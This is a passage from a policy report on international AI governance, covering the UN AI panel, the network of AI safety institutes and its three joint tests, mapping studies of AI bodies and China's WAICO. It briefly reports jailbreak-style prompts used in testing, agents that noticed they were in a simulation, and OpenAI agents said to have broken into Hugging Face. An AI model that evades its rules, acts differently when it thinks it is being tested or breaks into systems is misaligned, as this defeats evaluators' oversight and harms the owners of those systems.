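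Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel treated the incident as a problem of "agentic" AI. What the panel means by AI is unsettled. The General Assembly's resolution excludes military uses but does not define AI. The Safety Report avoids the problem by limiting itself to general-purpose systems, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. The UN panel has no such limit, so any subject it chooses implies a view of which technology matters. If it concentrates on autonomous agents, its work will seem remote to a government worried about software that screens welfare claims. If it tries to cover everything, it may repeat the mistake of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was broad and led to nothing in particular.

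### Who has used them

Both assessments have reached governments, but the uses that are easiest to document do not include policy decisions. The Safety Report's national advisers are supposed to promote its findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page that lists them. Australia's government put the second key update on its own website. At the India summit in February 2026, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo discussed the new edition with Bengio and the head of the UK's institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). None of these examples shows a regulator changing a rule. The first full edition came out in January 2025. By comparison, governments opened treaty talks within six months of the IPCC's first report.

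The UN panel has had less time. Only twelve days after the September brief, the National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon's *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026) used it to discuss human control and human rights. The commission is a public body in a country that did not attend Bletchley, but human rights commissions mostly advise. Governments also mentioned the panel in the UN's December 2025 text on the digital world, but it had no members until two months later, so the mention shows support for the institution rather than use of its findings.

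The panel's findings have only an indirect formal route to a government decision. In 2027, diplomats are to seek common understandings on priorities for AI governance. Under the resolution, they are to take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders. It does not mention the panel's reports, so the findings would first have to get into a Dialogue summary. By contrast, the members of the biodiversity treaty formally asked their scientific committee to consider IPBES's findings.

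## The record of the network of AI safety institutes

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel review other people's research, while the network of AI safety institutes, which grew out of the same summits as the Safety Report, runs its own tests. The institutes are government offices whose technical staff test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar offices in ten other countries, which often had British help.

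Most members of the network are not regulators. Britain's institute cannot compel companies to share their models, so it gets access to new models before release only when developers choose to provide it. The EU's member, the AI Office, is an exception because it also enforces the EU's AI Act.

### A forum with no treaty or budget

At the AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed cooperation on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists Germany and Italy among them, but neither was a member when the network launched in San Francisco on November 21. Ten institutes and offices launched it, representing Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and Kenya, which had not signed in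 Seoul.

The network launched 184 days after the Seoul statement, little more than a third of the time it took to set up the UN panel. The institutes already had staff, so the network didn't need a competition for members, and governments outside the group had no say. Three of the institutes had finished a joint test before the launch.

The founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), describes a forum for technical experts and sets four priorities:

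- advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and sharing the results;
- building common practices for testing, possibly through joint exercises;
- finding shared approaches, for example to interpreting test results;
- sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

Every priority begins with "we plan" and includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The text is not a treaty, and it gives the network no budget, secretariat, voting rule or power over AI companies. The institutes agreed to cooperate "in line with our mandates", meaning their existing domestic mandates, so a government can change what its institute does in the network by giving it new instructions.

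According to slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, the United States was the network's first chair, and the work had three tracks, on AI-generated content, testing, and risk assessment. A week after the launch, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether worries about the American institute's future would hamper cooperation.

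### Three joint tests

The network published three joint tests in its first eight months. Their main purpose was to find out whether institutes in different countries could test the same model and agree on the result.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
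| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four models, unnamed |
| Tasks | School math, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three parts | 10 | 9 |
| American role | Joint leader | Comments on the hacking results | None |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first test on a Meta model that anyone can download. The institutes knew that two of the three question sets were too easy to reveal much about the model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores still differed. On the math problems, the model first scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the American one. After sharing their code, the institutes traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their software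 extracted answers from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

A reading test produced a wider gap, which came from reasonable differences in method rather than a mistake. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, where staff had asked it to reason step by step and had spent longer refining the instructions. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, a gap like this would mean the same model needed them in the United States but not in Britain.

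The second test covered harmful requests. Singapore gave two models about 700 prompts involving privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated these into nine other languages, which made more than 6,000 new prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). An AI model graded the answers, and then people fluent in each language graded them as well.

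Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. The more useful finding for other testers was that the automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. They disagreed most often because the automated grader accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

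Differences in national law also complicated the shared test. Canada's graders judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. The copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt meant to provoke a copyright violation could not test for one.

Britain led a separate part of the second test, on hacking, which included 130,000 runs on a French question set alone. The institutes had learned from the first test and agreed on common software and prompts before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time reconciling results afterward.

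The third test covered AI agents. The part on fraud and data leaks gave them 156 tasks in each language and a set of simulated tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one model behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks and the other in about 23 percent. These figures include failures that were not dangerous, so they are less alarming than they look beside those of the second test. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using the tools badly, and in English about 30 percent of harmless tasks failed in execution. A few agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict what they would do outside one.

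The institutes used two automated graders this time and left their verdicts off the human graders' sheets. They also rewrote the instructions to define success as well as failure. Even so, the automated graders did worse than before. Depending on the language, one grader's verdicts differed from the human graders' on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other's on 23 to 41 percent, usually because the automated graders were too lenient. Disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

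In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models through 119 challenges and varied the settings one at a time. The choice of challenges affected the scores more than anything else they changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped, and ten attempts at each challenge gave results barely more certain than five. These findings matter most to institutes with little money, because they show which computing costs they can cut.

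### Who did the testing

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the reports on all three tests to record what each member had done. Singapore and Britain led part of every test and ran models in all three. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any test. Kenya wrote ten tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud for the third test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading guide.

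Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test does not by itself give an institute control over it. They caution that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully, and that the documents cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Even so, leadership is concentrated enough that the network would lose much of its capacity to run joint tests if Singapore or Britain lost interest, whereas an intergovernmental organization usually survives a single departure.

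### Dropping the word "safety"

The British and American governments changed the focus of their institutes in 2025. In February, a month after the second Trump administration took office, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to help industry develop voluntary standards. According to Korea AISI, the network's leadership was undecided from the Paris summit in February until July. The United States did not take part in the network's third test in July, although the testers used a version of a hacking benchmark that CAISI had built.

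Members met again in San Diego in December 2025, with CAISI as host. They confirmed that the network would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) points out that the new name drops the word "safety".

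The United States had a clear reason to prefer the narrower focus. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a release from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, justifies taking part as a way to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST published it on February 13, 2026, the day after the United States voted against appointing the UN's AI panel. Washington was willing to work on a technical AI subject with nine partners it found congenial, but it rejected a body open to all 193 UN members.

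It is less clear that the new mandate kept the United States in the network. No official account gives this as the reason, and the United States never formally left. Membership also requires very little, so it could easily have stayed under the old name. The best argument for an effect is that the United States was absent in July but hosted in December. But the hosts must have planned the San Diego meeting before the meeting confirmed the new name, so renewed American interest may have led to the network's new direction as much as resulted from it. The United States came back to a network that was drafting shared guidance. Nobody knows whether it would rejoin a joint test, because the network has not published one since.

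### From tests to written guidance

In February 2026 the network published a list of points on which its members agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British institute, sets out eight of them:

- Evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for.
- They should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should match a test's settings to its purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its typical use.
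- They should check the quality of their results, even when resources are limited.
- They should report each test separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- They should state how uncertain the results are, and make tests realistic enough to apply outside the laboratory.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to the points the network's members agreed on. The members left five questions open, including harder ones such as whether a test needs a theory of how the skill it measures could lead to real harm, and how much testers should publish about dangerous capabilities. They also could not agree on how flexible report templates should be. A regulator would need answers to at least the first two questions before writing a test into a rule.

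NIST claims that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing. The network's first full guidance supports that claim. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July, openly builds on the American guide and addresses third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test models for governments and businesses.

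Some of its advice closely matches the lessons of the joint tests. Evaluators should score all models the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model to find out what it can do. They should also check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

The guidance is narrow, however. It mostly covers how to measure capabilities with existing question sets, as the first joint test did. It leaves out tests of safeguards, the main subject of the second joint test, and tests of agents, the subject of the third. It also leaves out tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results, though shared interpretation was an aim in the founding text. The network may cover these subjects in later documents.

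The guidance came out 26 months after the Seoul statement, while the UN panel's preliminary report came out 21 months after the General Assembly's decision. The network was much quicker to start and to run tests, but slower to agree on a common text. The two texts are too different in kind for a strict comparison, and the network did not have to finish its guidance in time for a summit.

### Who uses the network's methods

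It is hard to name a regulator, standards body or company that has adopted the network's methods as its own. The nearest case is the EU's AI Office, which supervises AI companies and has practiced the shared methods. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names it as one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The written texts show others influencing the network. Its guidance cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already required companies' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and also follows an American guide.

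Software has spread further than guidance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the British institute's testing tools. The British institute might well have had this success without the network, although the joint tests did give other institutes practice with the same software.

AI companies have looked beyond the network for rules on outside testing. In September 2026, after several of them called for evaluators to work inside their offices, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions include editorial control for the evaluators, no payment that depends on their findings, and more than one evaluating organization at each company. The network's guidance covers how to test a model but not how an evaluator gains access to one. Adan and colleagues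 also took their standard for independent evaluation from AEF-1, a set of conditions developed outside the network. These examples are only weak evidence against the network, because its guidance was never meant to measure independence.

### The network in autumn 2026

Adan and colleagues looked for a fourth joint test and had found none by October 2026. Members have continued to meet, most recently in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes have each published a paper on one of the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about priorities when money is short. Each paper gives one institute's views and does not commit the others.

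Institutes now run joint tests in pairs. Researchers from Singapore and South Korea followed up the third test with 12 routine office tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, to see whether agents leak data when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes this work as a way for the two institutes to share expertise. Britain and Canada agreed in October to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Two institutes that trust each other can share more than ten can and need only each other's consent, but a method they agree on would still need wider acceptance to become international.

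Governments have also addressed AI safety outside the network, and on November 10 they issued a declaration in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) states that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Britain, the network's coordinator, will soon preside over the G20 group of large economies. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain should use that position to seek safeguards against losing control of AI, and that this requires both the United States and China, although China is not in the network.

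### A basis for rules, or a reflection of politics

The best argument for the network starts with the reading scores in the first test. A rule that depends on a test is of little use if three competent offices run the test and get three different results. Institutes can work on that problem before their governments agree on any limits, and with little political difficulty. If a government later needs a test for a law, a method that institutes in ten jurisdictions have already examined would be an obvious choice. Internet standards gained much of their authority through this kind of use.

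AI evaluators lose nothing right away by using a different method from everyone else, so they lack the pressure that made engineers converge. A powerful user would probably have to insist on a shared method, and the EU's AI Office has the clearest legal means to do so among the network's members.

The record from 2025 supports the skeptical view that a network with no mandate of its own will follow its members' governments. The chair's government changed, the leadership lapsed for months, the United States missed a test, and the network resumed with a narrower focus. American aims are now partly commercial. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI among CAISI's tasks. The British institute is also vulnerable because it depends on companies as well as ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to unreleased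 models has been under threat.

Shared methods have nevertheless held up better than shared activity. The third test used American software although no Americans took part, and CAISI later helped write guidance that nine other members accepted. The range of subjects on which members can agree looks more vulnerable. They plan to write next about AI agents, and advice on judging whether an agent is safe would apply directly to American products, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. CAISI would have more reason to resist that advice than advice on multiple-choice tests.

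## Mapping studies: how many AI bodies there are and who belongs to them

Dilution affects a whole field, so no single body's record can show it. Since 2024 several researchers and officials have tried to count AI bodies and agreements and work out which countries belong to each.

### Seven agreements and 118 absent countries

The best-known count appears in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which also recommended the UN's scientific panel. The body picked seven prominent agreements made outside the UN and checked how many each of the 193 UN member states had joined. The seven were the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), a 2022 declaration by GPAI's ministers, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations, and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

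A country counted as a party only if it had taken part itself, not just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union.

| Agreements joined | Countries |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

The 21 countries that joined four or more agreements hold 114 of the 211 memberships, slightly over half. The 118 countries that joined none include 48 of the 54 in Africa, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. One more is in the UN's Eastern European group, and none is in its Western group.

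The finding that only seven countries had joined all the agreements is not very informative. One of the agreements was a G7 statement, which only the seven G7 countries could join, so the total could not have been higher.

The figure of 118 is more informative, but it also depends on the sample. The advisory body left out regional texts, two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's members adopted. The sample also favored Europe. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), all 46 members of the Council of Europe took part in drafting its convention. They therefore make up 46 of the 75 countries that appear in the count.

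Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, replied to a leaked draft of the advisory body's report. He thought it natural for the G7 to lead, because AI had advanced the most in its member countries, so they had the most urgent need to act and the resources to do it. He also argued that small groups of like-minded governments had moved faster and achieved more than a body of 193 members could. He added that the count missed indirect participation. For example, the G7 invites African leaders to its summits, and 19 countries of the Global South had joined at least one effort by the OECD, GPAI, the G7 or the Bletchley summit.

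Kerry's first argument fits the United States much better than the rest of the G7. According to the UN panel's 2026 report, the United States held about 75 percent of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China held about 15 percent. All other countries, including the other six G7 members, held about 10 percent combined. China has never belonged to the G7, the OECD or GPAI.

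Some of the results he cited as evidence also did not last. He pointed to the EU's AI legislation, a Canadian bill, President Biden's executive order on AI and the interim International AI Safety Report. The EU's law survived, but the Canadian bill died when Parliament closed its session in January 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month.

### Participation since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count on the same terms, but participation has clearly widened. Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 91 countries and organizations endorsed the declaration within days of the end of India's AI summit. They included the United States and China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. Even if ten of the 91 were organizations,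 at least six would be countries that the 2024 count had recorded as absent from every initiative it covered. At least 102 UN members had still not signed.

Memberships overlap heavily among countries already active in international AI governance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others. Fourteen of the twenty belong to GPAI, and sixteen belong to the Friends Group of the Hiroshima Process, which supports the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. At least ten therefore belong to both. The researchers checked their choice of jurisdictions against a score that included participation in international AI governance, so the overlap is probably smaller among countries in general.

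| Group or text | Led by | Countries | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN | Open to all 193 | July 2026 |
| New Delhi declaration | India | 91, including organizations | February 2026 |
| Declaration on military uses of AI | United States | 58 | End of 2024 |
| Hiroshima Process Friends Group | G7 | 54 and the EU | July 2025 |
| Global Partnership on AI | OECD | 46 and the EU | 2026 |
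| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 38 | November 2026 |
| Pax Silica, on supply chains for chips and AI | United States | 25, including the EU | August 2026 |

### Many frameworks, few active governments

The number of bodies depends on what one counts. Kerry cites a Council of Europe list of some 450 AI governance initiatives, which includes the work of companies and campaign groups. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions. Guey and colleagues summarize that study as describing a field with no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labor.

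Technical standards have multiplied especially fast. The advisory body counted 3 AI-related standards from the three main standards organizations in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. The organizations had not agreed on definitions of common terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency".

Natorski asks why so many frameworks have produced so little participation. He drew on public documents, interviews with officials and his attendance at UN and military AI meetings up to mid-2025. The newer frameworks usually start with a few like-minded governments, which invite others later. The American declaration on military AI, for instance, grew from 47 countries in 2023 to 58 a year later. Membership can therefore rise without more governments having helped write the text.

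A few governments also have unusual influence over the texts. An official told Natorski that the chairman of the OECD's talks steered them toward principles the United States could accept. In the Council of Europe, governments negotiated the most sensitive parts of the convention behind closed doors at the United States' request. Companies, scientists and campaigners took part in nearly all these processes, but mostly in consultations before the bargaining began.

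Natorski also finds that countries have formed camps inside the UN. After the General Assembly adopted one AI resolution promoted by the United States and another promoted by China, each sponsor set up a group of supporters. The US group, co-led by Morocco, has around 70 countries, and the Chinese group, co-led by Zambia, has around 80. He concludes that the UN has added a layer alongside the smaller frameworks rather than replacing them.

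His statement that only a few states take part continuously is less independent than it looks, because he introduces it with the advisory body's report. His own evidence is stronger on who controls the texts than on how many countries are active.

### China's new organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had no members when Guey and colleagues mapped it in June 2026. They compared its stated design with 14 other AI bodies and texts, chosen to represent Western groups, the UN system, regional strategies and Chinese initiatives. They recorded how each one admits members and whether it has a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. They also scored what each one emphasizes, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each theme:

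orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that fully stressed sovereignty, development, openness and safety but ignored rights would score 2. WAICO scored 2, the UN panel and Global Dialogue together scored 0, and the EU's AI Act scored −2. Guey and colleagues conclude that no established global body is both open to every state and devoted mainly to sovereignty and development. Besides WAICO, only a declaration China issued in 2023 occupies that position.

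The gap is narrower than this conclusion suggests. UNESCO's recommendation, which is also open to all, scored 1, and China's 2023 declaration scored 1.5. Scoring one theme differently would have closed the gap, and nobody has yet tested whether other coders would give the same scores. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though they declare no competing interests.

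The mapping studies published predictions that others could check, and the first evidence came within weeks, when 29 countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) names eight more that signed at the end of the month, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia.

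The prediction that WAICO's members would come mainly from developing countries missing from Western-led bodies looks right. The prediction that it would set no political test for entry also looks right, at least judging by a report from the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions only the UN Charter and general aims such as safety and fairness. Overlap with GPAI also seems small, as predicted, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

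WAICO is an intergovernmental organization rather than a spin-off body, and it is still being set up. According to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on November 9 that 38 countries were founding members, that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, and that China would work to bring the organization into operation. The founders took 355 days to get from proposal to signature, while governments at the UN took 338 days to agree on the scientific panel's terms. A willing coalition with a single sponsor was therefore no faster at this stage, although a treaty is a bigger undertaking.

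### Did exclusion create it?

Chinese officials present WAICO as an answer to exclusion. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping describes it as a response to the call of the Global South. Guterres said at the same event that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The 2024 count makes the officials' claim plausible, because most of WAICO's members come from regions where few countries had joined any of the bodies counted.

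But several founders were not excluded. China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia belong to the G20 and so had a part in its AI principles, and Serbia and Georgia belong to the Council of Europe. All the founders also already had seats in the General Assembly, which had decided in 2024 to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, so they did not need a new organization just to get a seat.

China, WAICO's sponsor, offers practical benefits that a seat at the UN does not. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centers with regional blocs, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Ethiopia's government said it joined because of its commitment to digital transformation and technological cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced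 global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). It may have had grievances it did not mention, but the practical benefits are reason enough to join.

Exclusion probably explains China's motives better than its partners'. The United States justified joining GPAI in 2020 as a way to counter China, which gave China good reason to build its own organization. For most of the partners, joining requires little and rules out few other options. Kazakhstan, for example, joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed WAICO's agreement three weeks later.

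### The Global Dialogue

The General Assembly responded to these separate efforts by establishing the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in the same resolution that created the scientific panel. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members sat with companies, scientists and civil society. The agenda covered AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights, and included a session called "Dialogue of Dialogues".

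Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which revealed a basic disagreement over priorities. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Kerry had argued in 2024 that, for this reason, the UN should concentrate on access and capacity and leave the risks to smaller groups.

The Dialogue has few means of connecting AI initiatives. The advisory body wanted two meetings a year and an AI office in the UN Secretariat to act as "glue" between initiatives. Governments have so far scheduled one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarize, without naming the speakers, a private discussion held after Geneva. Several participants called the outcome a glass half full, and some saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance,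 while others found the talks abstract.

Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) warned in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN's summits on the information society drew steady criticism for producing few tangible results. They advised the Dialogue to seek commitments whose progress outsiders could track and to build on the Internet Governance Forum's network.

Even parts of the UN system keep adding bodies. Four days before the Dialogue opened, the ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives. The same week in Geneva, a Chinese government-affiliated academy invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models. The network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China, already does similar work.

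### Two proposals from 2026

In the Financial Times on July 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others, calling it a "simple framework" for advanced AI. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, grant that this would be better than leaving each country to improvise. But they object that Altman does not mention the UN, and they argue that companies should be heard but should not set the terms.

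Both critics had served on the UN advisory body. Their alternative is an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common safety tests and incident reporting and give the network of institutes a global home. Yet they would also start with a coalition of willing states, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". They agree with Altman on speed and differ mainly on who leads the small group and whether it intends to become universal.

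British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on November 30 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to pursue this agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

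The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which Altman's forum might leave out. But the G20 works by consensus, so the compact would have to go through the procedure that spin-off bodies exist to avoid. Most of the 118 countries in the 2024 count would again have no direct seat, though the African Union would represent its members.

### What a map can and cannot show

A map of memberships reliably shows which countries are absent and where memberships overlap, but not why. A country may be absent because it wasn't invited, has too few diplomats to attend, or doesn't care. Natorski finds both limited capacity and indifference among UN members. A country absent from the seven sampled agreements may still have an AI policy. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge analyzed 327 official documents from the G20 and from regional organizations in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, and argues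 that the usual story of a race between great powers misrepresents international AI policy.

Overlapping membership is even harder to interpret. Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica and WAICO and has a seat on the ITU's new commission. It might use the first for chip supplies, the second for training and the third for internet access without any conflict, even though a map of memberships would suggest divided loyalties. Dilution would require more than overlap, such as Kazakhstan citing one group's principles to refuse a rule agreed in another.

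Some American officials already see overlap as a problem. The State Department drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries not to join initiatives that duplicate existing ones, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the department had not sent the letter by August and that the draft named neither China nor WAICO. The quoted line is about loyalty and gives no example of a decision that a second membership had weakened.

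To find such a decision, a researcher would have to start with a rule that a government dropped, delayed or softened, and search that government's records for the bodies it cited as a reason. The mapping studies start from membership lists, so they can suggest where to look, for example among the countries that belong to both GPAI and WAICO, but they cannot show what those countries did.

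## Surveys and experiments on legitimacy

A body's membership is weak evidence of whether anyone accepts its work. Political scientists have studied acceptance more directly, mostly by asking ordinary citizens about large organizations such as the UN and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to a spin-off body on AI, but the research does show which features of an international body people care about.

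### Procedure and performance

Researchers usually trace legitimacy to either procedure or performance. On the procedural account, people accept an organization's authority because of how it works, regardless of its results. They might trust the UN climate talks because many groups take part, or distrust the IMF because some states have more say than others. On the performance account, people judge an organization by its effects, and might trust the World Health Organization because it prevents epidemics. The distinction goes back to Fritz Scharpf, who used it to ask what could justify the European Union's authority.

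People debating AI bodies argue about both procedure and performance. The American delegate who complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN chose its scientific panel was objecting to procedure. Supporters of small expert groups mostly appeal to performance, and expect quick, useful reports to win people over.

An ordinary survey has trouble separating the effects of fair procedures and good results on an organization's legitimacy. Someone who already likes the UN will probably call its procedures fair and its results good, even if neither opinion caused the liking. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly giving each respondent one of several short descriptions of an organization, each mentioning one quality. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so any difference in their ratings that is too large to be chance must come from the descriptions.

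### What raises citizens' confidence

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports such an experiment on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Respondents read a sentence about an organization, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a description. The experiment covered the UN's work on security, its work on climate change, and the IMF.

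Each of the six qualities raised confidence:

| Quality in the description | Type | Rise in confidence (0 to 10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Transparent decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Performance | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Performance | 0.368 |
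| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

The largest rise is about as big as the gap between the control group's confidence in the Security Council and in the IMF. Dellmuth and colleagues count the speed of decisions as part of efficiency, so speed may itself give a body some legitimacy. Equal say, the main thing a universal organization can offer and a small body cannot, had the smallest effect. But the experiment compared each group only with the control group, so the ranking of the six effects is less certain than the finding that all six are above zero.

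The results also varied by topic. For the IMF, every quality except equal say had a clear effect. For security, only the two democratic qualities did, and for climate change, none did. Splitting the data by topic leaves fewer answers in each group, which makes effects harder to detect. People may also have already made up their minds about climate change, and the same could happen with AI.

In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) found that people wanted environmental groups and scientific institutions, but not businesses, to take part in global climate policy. Excluding civil society lowered legitimacy, and changing an existing practice had a stronger effect than the practice itself. A spin-off body that excludes groups that its parent includes might therefore lose more support than one created from scratch.

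A small body whose procedure looks irregular may also have less room for mistakes. In experiments in Germany and Britain on international agreements about air pollution, people were less tolerant of poor results when the procedure was also poor. Domination by one country is another risk. According to Dellmuth and colleagues, Tana Johnson found that organizations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states a special say.

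### Does giving up the veto cost legitimacy?

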